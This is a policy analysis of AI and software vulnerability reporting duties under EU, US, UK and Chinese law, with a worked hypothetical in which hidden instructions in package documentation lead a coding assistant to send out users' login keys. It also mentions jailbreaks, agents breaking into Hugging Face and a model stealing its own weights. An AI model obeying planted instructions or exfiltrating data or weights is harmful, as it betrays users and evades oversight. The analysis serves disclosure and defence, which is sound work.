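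Safeguard bypasses are again the hardest flaws to classify. EU law's definition of a cyber threat includes actions that could harm people other than a system's users, so it might cover a bypass that produces instructions for a weapon. The American information-sharing law is narrower. But a vulnerability counts as exploited only if someone acts without the system owner's permission. A person who bypasses the safeguards of a model on their own computer is the owner, so this condition is not met. On a hosted service, the owner is the company, which has forbidden the bypass, so the argument for requiring a report is stronger. AI companies are unlikely to accept that reading without a clear statement from the Commission.

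The European Commission hasn't explained how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. In its March draft, it said it might address this later, but the topics listed in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* don't include it.

### The AI Act's incident duties

The AI Act is concerned with harm, whatever its cause. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction or other failure leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

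- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can qualify without an attacker. For example, a hiring system that illegally marks down women could qualify through the third result, but it does not belong on the CVE list, and the Cyber Resilience Act provides no way to report it.

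Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The companies must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach it.

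Article 55 of the AI Act sets no fixed reporting deadlines. Specific deadlines appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign.

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. Article 73's deadlines closely resemble the Code's.

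| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

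These deadlines are for the first report. Under the Code, the company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Article 73 deadlines run from when the provider, or sometimes the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, while the Code's run from when the company learns that its model was involved. That could be weeks after the harm if a business customer is slow to tell the company.

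The five-day category is the most relevant to security flaws. The Code's examples of it are cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself. A developer that signed the Code should therefore report stolen weights to the AI Office before anyone is hurt, whereas California, New York and Illinois would require a report only after an injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California judged to be below its threshold, would also be a strong candidate for a report, at least if OpenAI had already released the model in the EU.

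Article 73 will take longer to have any effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the AI Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, had postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment came into force on 27 July. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the law lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have no effect until the rules that define those systems start.

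### An exploited prompt injection in a coding assistant

Suppose a company in Dublin sells an AI assistant that programmers install in their code editors. The assistant sends its requests to a model that an American developer runs on its own servers. The model is well above the systemic-risk threshold, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

An attacker publishes a useful software package and hides an instruction in its documentation for any AI assistant that reads it to collect the login keys on the computer and send them to an address. When a programmer asks an assistant how to use the package, the assistant reads the documentation and follows the hidden instruction.

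On the morning of Tuesday 12 January 2027, a customer sends the Dublin company logs showing its keys leaving the network. The company's staff try the same package on a test machine, and the attack works in 14 of 20 attempts. By 3 p.m. they are reasonably certain that a criminal has exploited a vulnerability in their product.

The Dublin company's early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday, and its notification by 3 p.m. on Friday 15 January. Both go through ENISA's platform to Ireland's response team, which passes them to teams in the other countries where the assistant is on sale. If the company sends the warning at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, and deadlines are still calculated as they were in October, the platform will show the notification as due at 5 p.m. on Thursday, 22 hours before the actual deadline.

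On 20 January the company releases a new version that asks the programmer for permission before sending anything to a new address. This also stops differently worded attacks, unless the programmer clicks "yes" without reading. Counting from that release, the final report is due by 3 February. But the company had already blocked the attacker's address on 13 January. If that was a mitigating measure, the deadline is 27 January, which is the safer date to use.

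The company must also warn its customers. They need to know quickly, because installing the new version doesn't make their stolen keys safe, and only they can replace those keys.

**The American developer's report.** On 14 January, the Dublin company tells the developer about the attack. If the developer judges this to be a serious cybersecurity breach that involved its model, its first report to the AI Office is due by 19 January. The theft of one hobbyist's password probably isn't serious, but the theft of keys to a bank's payment system would be. The AI Act's definition includes indirect causes, so the developer would have a weak case for not reporting on the grounds that the assistant caused the problem by letting the model send data without asking, though that is a fair point about who should fix it.

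Two companies have then reported one attack to different authorities. The Irish team may know the details of the assistant, while the AI Office may know whether other products use the same model. Neither law contains an obvious step for comparing the two reports, which go through separate channels. If the AI Office finds a wider problem, the Irish team may hear of it late.

Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't apply to the Dublin company, and it still won't after December 2027, because coding assistants aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

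Changing a fact or two changes the reports.

| What happens | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The attack as described | The Dublin company reports | The developer reports if the breach is serious |
| One company makes both the assistant and the model | That company reports | The same company reports again if the breach is serious |
| A researcher finds the flaw before any attacker does | No report | No report |
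| The assistant works only on a web page | Probably no report | The developer reports if the breach is serious |
| The assistant works only on a web page and uses a small model | Probably no report | No report |
| The installed assistant uses a small open model | The Dublin company reports | No report |
| The attacker uses the stolen keys to cause lasting damage to a power grid | The Dublin company reports | The developer reports within two days |

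The case in the second row is realistic, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding assistants that use their own models. In that case, the company would have to file one report within 24 hours and might have to file another within five days.

In the fifth row, the programmers lose their keys as before, but neither law requires a report. The best reason for treating the web version differently is that the company can fix it for everyone at once, so users have nothing to install. That is a better argument for a less urgent report than for no report, since the stolen keys still need replacing. The NIS2 directive may require a report if the company is large enough, and data protection law may require one if the attacker took personal data.

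### How a finder can report

The third row applies to outside researchers. Under Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, threat, incident or near miss to a national response team or ENISA. This is much broader than the manufacturer's duty because it includes vulnerabilities that haven't been exploited. The response team must keep the information confidential, and reporting creates no extra obligations for the person who reports.

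ENISA hasn't yet added voluntary reports to its platform. It tells finders to contact the relevant national team directly and warns that a report from anyone other than a manufacturer might be marked invalid. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI assistant sold in all 27 EU countries therefore has to work out which team to contact. ENISA isn't strictly late, because Article 15, which covers voluntary reports, doesn't seem to be among the provisions that took effect early.

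A team may deal with mandatory reports before voluntary ones. If a voluntary report is about an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the team must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. Article 15 has no matching requirement for an unexploited flaw, so the manufacturer may not hear about it. The finder can ask the team to act as coordinator or tell the manufacturer directly.

Reporting a vulnerability to the developer should become somewhat easier. From December 2027, manufacturers must give users a single point of contact for vulnerabilities and other matters, and it can't consist only of automated tools. Under this rule, Rich Barton-Cooper, who got an automated reply when he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, would have had a right to another way of reaching the company. The rule doesn't say how soon a person must answer.

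ENISA is a CVE numbering authority, so it can also help a manufacturer get a CVE identifier. The CVE rules still determine whether a flaw in a model qualifies for one. With the manufacturer's agreement, ENISA adds publicly known vulnerabilities to the European Vulnerability Database.

### When a country may hold back a report

A response team normally has to share a manufacturer's report with the other countries without delay. In exceptional circumstances, it may wait if it has good cybersecurity reasons, but only for as long as is strictly necessary. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the team decides, and the manufacturer's own deadlines don't change. The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to share the report.

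The law gives an ongoing coordinated disclosure as one possible reason for delaying a report. If the hidden sentence also worked on three rival coding assistants, and a coordinator had arranged for all four companies to publish on the same day, Ireland's team could wait until then to share the Dublin company's report with the other countries' teams. That would protect the rivals' customers from a leak, but it would keep the other teams from looking for attacks in the meantime. Because anyone can copy the attack as text, a delay of a few days is easier to justify than one of several weeks.

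A stricter exception also limits what ENISA sees. The manufacturer has to indicate in its 72-hour notification that at least one of three conditions applies:

- as far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the vulnerability only in the country that received the report
- sharing the report further would probably harm that country's essential interests
- sharing it would itself create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk

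ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that someone has raised security grounds. If it sees a risk to the whole EU market, it must recommend that the team share the full report, but it can't order the team to.

A software company cannot easily judge the second condition, because it would have to know what its government considers essential. Officials might have to suggest that the condition applies. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* refers companies to Delegated Regulation 2026/881, where the Commission set out more detailed terms for delays.

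The first condition would rarely apply to a coding assistant with customers across Europe. The third could apply if the company had no fix and the attack consisted of a single sentence. The Irish team would then be the only public body with the full report until it decided to share it.

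## Governments that also exploit vulnerabilities: US, UK and Chinese rules

Intelligence agencies and police forces use unfixed vulnerabilities to get into phones and computers. A government that learns of one can help the developer fix it, or keep it secret and exploit it. Someone who finds a vulnerability and expects the government to exploit it may tell only the developer, publish it at once, or tell nobody. The United States and the UK have written procedures for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. China requires developers to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts believe Chinese spies exploit some of them.

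An agency that keeps a vulnerability secret can hurt people it never meant to attack. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Many victims hadn't installed the two-month-old patch, and an earlier warning would have given them years to do so.

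### The US equities process

The US government set up its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 to decide what to do with zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the developer doesn't know about. The journalist Kim Zetter recounts in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the process stayed classified until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying a news report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. They didn't mention that agencies had failed to follow the process for its first three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that only the NSA had been reviewing the vulnerabilities it held, and that it did so internally.

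In November 2017 the White House published a new charter. A review board makes the decisions, with members from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The NSA takes part as one of the Defense Department's agencies, and also serves as the board's secretariat. The process runs like this:

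1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. After a decision to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the developer.
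5. After a decision to keep it, the board reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again.

The charter divides the criteria into four groups. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether a fix is possible. The other three groups cover the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations; the effect on the government's relations with companies; and the effect on its relations with other countries. Under the charter, the government should disclose a vulnerability unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

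Katie Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can answer the defensive questions reliably. She told Zetter that Microsoft may know how many direct customers use a piece of code, but not how many other companies have built it into medical devices or banking machines. Model developers have the same problem because they often can't see which products contain their models.

US agencies don't have to submit a vulnerability to the review board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. They report these cases only to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there were. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) describes the best-known example of a bought flaw, which let the FBI into the San Bernardino killer's iPhone. The FBI never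 gave Apple the details and said it hadn't bought the rights to them. A seller can therefore prevent the full board from reviewing a flaw by insisting on a confidentiality clause.

Congress requires ODNI to publish some figures each year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that developers went on to patch, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

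The 39 disclosures are hard to interpret without the number of vulnerabilities the board kept secret. Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the vulnerabilities it reviewed. If 39 was 90% of that year's decisions, the board kept about four, and if it was half, the board kept 39. Neither figure would include the exempt purchases. When Zetter wrote, ODNI had published an appendix only for 2023, although the requirement goes back to 2018.

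Only the reporting requirement is law. A president can change everything else, as long as the administration tells the intelligence committees in Congress. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who once worked for CISA, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

### Would the board consider a flaw in a model?

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Hidden text that makes an assistant send out its user's email fits this definition. A safeguard bypass that produces instructions for a weapon fits badly, and a hiring model that marks down women doesn't fit at all.

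The charter also excludes some weaknesses, including misuse of a device's available features and the discovery that a system has no security features by design. An agency could argue that following instructions is an available feature of a model, and that nobody designed language models to separate commands from data. I think that argument fails for the email assistant, because its maker intended to protect the user's messages, but it is reasonable for a general weakness in the underlying model.

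If a flaw falls outside the process's definition of a vulnerability, the agency that found it has no duty to submit it to the board and may keep it secret without hearing from the departments that would argue for disclosure. The narrow definition that keeps safeguard bypasses off the CVE list therefore also lets an agency withhold them.

The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has a seat on the board. The two conventional vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were new and unknown to the public, so the charter seems to apply to them. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said whether the board was involved, and CAISI doesn't seem to have publicly promised to keep its test findings out of the process.

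CISA gives outside finders a clearer promise by exempting reports made through its disclosure programme from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. A finder who reports to another agency can't assume the exemption applies, and it doesn't cover flaws the NSA had already found.

### The UK process and GCHQ's two jobs

In the UK, the NCSC helps companies fix flaws, while its parent agency, GCHQ, may exploit them. When the two published their own Equities Process in 2018, the NCSC acknowledged that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find".

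Three bodies make the decisions. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies considers each vulnerability first, and harder cases go to GCHQ's Equity Board. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the board's chair is a senior civil servant who usually comes from the NCSC and answers to its chief executive. The chief executive also chairs an oversight committee, which can decide cases that the board refers to it.

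The UK's criteria are simpler than the American ones. Officials ask what could be done to fix or limit the problem, how much intelligence the flaw would provide, and how much risk it poses to the UK and its allies if others find it. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that when GCHQ decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision within twelve months.

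The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the UK's publication of its equities process but objected that the decision-makers "seem to come almost exclusively from the British intelligence community". Other departments may join the Equity Board when required, but GCHQ didn't name them, according to *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. The US board has permanent seats for departments with commercial and diplomatic interests.

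The UK has stronger outside oversight. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who reviews how the intelligence agencies use their powers, began inspecting the process at the request of GCHQ's director. *The Equities Process*, published by the Commissioner's office (IPCO), explains that regulations gave this oversight a legal basis on 8 December 2022. After two visits in 2019, IPCO found that GCHQ was making "careful, evidence-based decisions about individual vulnerabilities", but asked how well it assessed the combined risk of all the vulnerabilities it kept.

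That criticism applies especially well to AI. If GCHQ kept five prompt injections that worked on assistants built on the same model, each might look minor, but one criminal who understood the model's underlying weakness could probably find all five.

There is evidence that GCHQ discloses serious flaws. Tech Monitor reported that Microsoft's bug bounty programme had ranked the NCSC among its top five contributors that year. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop software that could have let malware spread from computer to computer, as EternalBlue did. The disclosure does not show what GCHQ kept secret that year, and Lawfare used it to point out how little data exists on either country's process.

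GCHQ hasn't explained whether its process for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose covers a model's behaviour. IPCO describes the process as covering "vulnerabilities found in technology", which is broad enough to include prompt injections and perhaps safeguard bypasses. GCHQ excludes vulnerabilities in products that the maker no longer supports, since nobody would issue a patch. That exception might apply to an open-weight model that its developer has stopped updating, even if thousands of companies still run it. AISI is part of a civilian department, so the process probably doesn't apply to flaws its testers find unless the testers pass them to GCHQ.

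The UK has made outside finders a promise much like CISA's. SecurityWeek reports that vulnerabilities sent to the NCSC through its page on the reporting platform HackerOne do not go through the equities process. But the NCSC set up that page for flaws in government websites and systems, so someone with a bypass for a commercial chatbot would be wise to ask the NCSC in writing whether the promise applies.

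### China's 48-hour rule

China's industry ministry, cyberspace regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021. They took effect on 1 September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). Under Article 7, a company that makes hardware or software must report a vulnerability in its product to the industry ministry within two days.

English-language accounts disagree about who must report vulnerabilities to the ministry. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products* place the duty on vendors. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a lawyers' guide, places it on network operators. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that researchers must report too.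 The reading that the duty falls on vendors is the best supported, because the rules only encourage independent researchers to report.

Chinese rules bar researchers from publishing details of a vulnerability before the developer has a fix, unless the researcher, the developer and the authorities agree. Researchers also may not give an unpublished vulnerability to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a prompt injection that works on three American assistants may therefore tell the three companies, but apparently not CERT/CC.

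China requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability whether or not anyone has exploited it, so the government usually learns of it before a patch exists. The EU sets a shorter deadline but requires reports only of exploited vulnerabilities.

A 2021 case suggests that China's industry ministry expects more than the written rules require. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used by companies worldwide, and followed ordinary good practice by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. Alibaba wasn't the program's maker, so the rules didn't require it to tell the ministry. The ministry still suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

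### Do the reports reach China's hackers?

In *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) used China's published rules and the websites of the bodies involved to trace where vulnerability reports go. The ministry's platform passes them to CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, and to a centre under the police ministry. CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability information with technical partners. Cary and Del Rosso found that these included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign spying; a company that had worked for the military; and a university research centre with military ties.

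| Step | Evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report to the industry ministry within 48 hours | The 2021 rules | Documented |
| The ministry passes reports to CNCERT/CC and the police ministry's centre | The 2021 rules | Documented |
| CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability information with a state security office | Chinese websites that Cary and Del Rosso examined | The partnership is documented, but which reports the office sees is an inference |
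| Chinese state hackers use zero-days | Many investigations by companies and governments | Well supported |
| They used a particular flaw because its developer reported it under the rules | No public case | Inference |

Other evidence supports the general picture but does not prove the last step. In 2024 someone leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government clients. In the leaked chat logs, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

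This is good evidence that the Chinese government collects vulnerabilities from researchers and gives some of them to hackers, but it comes from a contest that began three years before the rules. The security ministry also ran its own vulnerability database long before 2021, and Cary and Del Rosso estimated that about 150 security companies supply it with nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities a year. China already had a supply of vulnerabilities before the 48-hour rule, so it is hard to tell how much the rule added.

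Microsoft's 2022 security report described a rise in zero-day use by Chinese groups and said it probably reflected the first full year of China's rules. The timing fits, but one year's increase could have other causes, such as better detection. *China* (2024), by the French security company Intrinsec, has a chapter on the rules' measured impact and another on why that impact is relative. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* finds that the rules, together with contests, incentives and contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable vulnerabilities.

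Other accounts are less cautious. In its introduction to *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, an interview with Cary, The Record wrote that the Atlantic Council report makes clear that China shares the information with state-sponsored hackers. The US commission wrote in 2022 that the security ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Both may be right, and the commission may have had better sources than it could cite. But the public evidence shows access and opportunity, and doesn't trace any particular flaw from a developer's report to an attack.

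China describes the rules as ordinary security regulation. The industry ministry said its 2019 draft was meant to implement the Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). The final rules include duties familiar to vulnerability coordinators. According to Garrigues, companies must verify a flaw at once, notify the upstream supplier immediately if the flaw is in someone else's component, and guide users on protecting themselves. Chinese agencies also accuse the NSA of hacking Chinese institutions, and EternalBlue lends some support to the accusation that the NSA hoards vulnerabilities.

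China has published no limit on how it may use the vulnerabilities reported to it. The UK and the US describe how they decide whether to keep a flaw secret, but China has no known equivalent, and no known promise to keep developers' reports away from its intelligence services. In August 2025 Microsoft acted on this concern. It stopped giving working attack code to companies in its early-warning programme from countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China.

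**AI products in China.** The 2021 rules cover software without singling out AI, so a flaw that lets strangers read a chatbot user's files should be reportable. It is doubtful whether safeguard bypasses are reportable, in China or elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the ministry keeps a separate database for flaws in AI products, and what that database would accept. Companies must also notify upstream suppliers. If a Chinese company finds a flaw in an open-source program that runs its models, it has to tell the program's maintainers immediately and the ministry within two days. The ministry could then hold the details of an unpatched flaw in software that American and European companies also use.

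### What a spy could do with an AI flaw

There seems to be no public case of a government exploiting a flaw in a model's behaviour that a finder reported to it, so the rest of this section is about incentives.

The most useful flaws are probably in the conventional software around models. Google's threat intelligence group tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related programs over the 20 months to August 2026, and more than 1,500 of those became public in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Many companies use a gateway, a program that passes their staff's requests to several models. An attacker who takes over the gateway can read the staff's prompts, which may contain personal data or source code, and steal the keys the company uses to reach each model. Attackers have already exploited such a flaw in LiteLLM. But Google confirmed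 attacks on only a handful of the flaws it tracked, so the number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how often anyone uses them.

An agency that wants a diplomat's correspondence could use prompt injection instead of breaking into the phone. It could send an email with hidden instructions for the diplomat's AI assistant to collect the files. But the attack may fail on most attempts, and each failure leaves the instructions in the diplomat's inbox and perhaps in the developer's logs. An agency that needs to stay hidden might prefer an ordinary software exploit that works every time.

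Keeping a flaw secret is more attractive when the target runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The developer can't change that copy or see its logs, so the flaw may last as long as the target keeps the model. An American agency may also see less reason to disclose a flaw in a foreign model, because the charter's defensive criteria depend on how many people at risk use the product. That would be a mistake for popular open-weight models, since American companies also run Chinese ones. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, but the jailbreaking technique it used was already common.

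A safeguard bypass gives an agency the model's abilities, not someone else's data, so it is most useful to a government that the developer won't serve. A bypass that got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities would be of little use to the NSA, which reportedly has access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but it could be valuable to an agency in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell.

The NSA has more roles in this field than any other body:

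- It collects foreign intelligence, which includes exploiting vulnerabilities.
- It is a member of the equities board's Defense delegation and runs the board's secretariat.
- It advises companies on how to deploy AI systems and how to run disclosure programmes.
- It speaks for its department in advising the Treasury on Gold Eagle.
- It uses AI to look for vulnerabilities itself.

eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that officials were impressed by the model's speed. They didn't tell Bloomberg, which first reported the story, what the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of any of the bugs. It is also unclear whether the government has used Mythos for attacks. No public evidence shows the NSA misusing one role to help another. Still, a company that reports a vulnerability to a scheme the NSA advises can't see what separates the people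 who read the report from the people who break into computers.

### How AI changes the choice

AI-assisted searches affect how many flaws a government holds and how long they stay secret. OpenAI's Linux scan confirmed more than 40 times as many bugs as the US government disclosed under the equities process in fiscal year 2023. The equities board discusses flaws individually and can take a week over each. If the NSA gets similar results, the board will have to rank flaws in bulk or let agencies decide alone.

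Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI requires changes to the American process. Melissa Hathaway, who advised two presidents on cybersecurity, also sees a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. In her abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), she calls for governments, developers and response teams to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally.

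*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if companies use AI to find and fix their own bugs, fewer will remain for governments to exploit. Agencies could respond by becoming more reluctant to disclose the flaws they still have, but that would be unwise because the same tools make it more likely that someone else will find them.

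A 2017 RAND study of one collection of zero-days estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the chance that others disclose a given flaw within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25). If AI raised the yearly rate to 30%, the chance would be about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The 30% is illustrative because nobody has published a current rate. The US board reconsidered and disclosed ten flaws in 2023, which could have helped to estimate the current rate, but ODNI didn't explain why the board changed its mind.

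Flaws in a model's behaviour may stay secret for even less time, because anyone with a chatbot account can search for new wordings, and many hobbyists do. This strengthens the case for disclosing a prompt injection quickly, provided the developer can do something about it. Disclosure can help even if the developer can't fix the flaw, though an agency may argue otherwise. The developer can still limit what the assistant is allowed to do, and its customers can decide not to connect it to their email.

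### The open letter against the EU's reporting duty

In October 2023 more than 50 security experts, including people from Google, the security company ESET and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, raised the same conflict in a letter to the EU officials negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft would have required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, often before a patch existed.

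The experts argued that governments could use the reports for intelligence or surveillance. Dozens of agencies would have access to a list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which criminals and foreign spies would try to steal. The experts also argued that developers might become less willing to accept reports from researchers if each one could trigger a duty to tell the state. They wanted lawmakers to delete the duty or, failing that, change it.

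| What the letter asked for | What the final law contains |
|---|---|
| No report until a fix is available, then a report within 72 hours | A warning within 24 hours, with or without a fix |
| A ban on using reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks | No express ban, though response teams must protect the information |
| No duty to report flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited | A duty only when a malicious actor has exploited the flaw |
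| Fewer agencies with access to unpatched flaws | Delays in sharing under exceptional circumstances |

The change on good-faith research largely answers the third argument, and it will help people who test AI assistants from their own accounts. The law's treatment of access is a partial answer. When a national team holds back a report, fewer agencies see it, but the team itself belongs to a government that may have its own intelligence services. Holding back the report doesn't protect against misuse by that government.

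The missing ban is understandable because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so lawmakers in Brussels had little power to tell a country's intelligence service what it may use. The law also covers only vulnerabilities that attackers already know about, when secrecy protects much less and other companies need a warning. These justifications don't apply to China's rule.

### Remedies

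A finder can avoid the conflict of interest by reporting to a coordinator with no stake in exploiting flaws. CERT/CC comes closest among the established coordinators, but the Department of War sponsors its parent institute. A coordinator with private or international funding would be more independent, but AI developers, an obvious source of funding, have interests of their own. Such a coordinator would still have to obey the law of the country where it works.

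Some people want to separate the defensive agency from the intelligence agency. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, opposed this. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reports his view that a separate NCSC would have less say in which flaws GCHQ keeps secret. His argument has merit, since the NCSC's chief executive now chairs the committee that oversees those decisions. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* (2018) also describes the chief executive as the final arbiter and notes the tension in the NCSC's position inside GCHQ. The arrangement may well lead to more disclosure, but it does nothing to reassure outside researchers. It would help if an independent coordinator received their reports while the NCSC kept its vote on disclosure.

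CISA and the NCSC already promise not to use some of the flaws reported to them. Governments could turn these promises into law and extend them to every public body that receives reports of AI flaws, including CAISI, AISI and Gold Eagle. This would directly address finders' worry that agencies will exploit what they report, and the agencies would lose little because they could still use flaws they discover themselves.

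Enforcement is harder, because if a researcher reports a flaw and the NSA later uses it, the agency can say it already knew. A dated, sealed record of every flaw an agency holds would let an inspector check that claim. The rule should also require the agency to reconsider any retained flaw that an outsider reports, since the report proves that someone else can find it. If an intelligence agency objects that matching reports against its secret list would give too many people access to the list, the secretariat or an inspector could do the matching.

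A US or UK ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would not bind China. Researchers therefore have reason to be careful about which government they tell, but this is a poor excuse for the US and UK to leave their own promises vague. Foreign researchers also find many flaws in American products. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), which studies how disclosure laws affect the international research community, warns that debates about these laws often overlook that community.

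The ODNI figures show that a government can publish a count of the flaws it discloses without apparent harm. A more useful report would add how many flaws the board kept, how many skipped review under the exceptions, how long agencies had held the ones they disclosed, and how many developers fixed them. Counting flaws in AI systems separately would show whether agencies treat them as vulnerabilities. If that count were zero for several years, Congress could ask whether the definition of a vulnerability was the reason.

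An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, also wants to know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. That number would be more informative than the total. A rival might also learn something from it about the state of American hacking operations, but very little if the figure covered a whole year.

Canada and the UK are better placed to have their statistics checked. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, says its framework puts its decisions under the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency and a committee of parliamentarians. The UK's commissioner can inspect GCHQ's records. Reviewers in either country could publish a yearly count and confirm that no report from an outside finder had gone into the process. The commissioner could start with the reports made through the NCSC's HackerOne page, where the NCSC already promises this, because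 there are probably few enough to check one by one.
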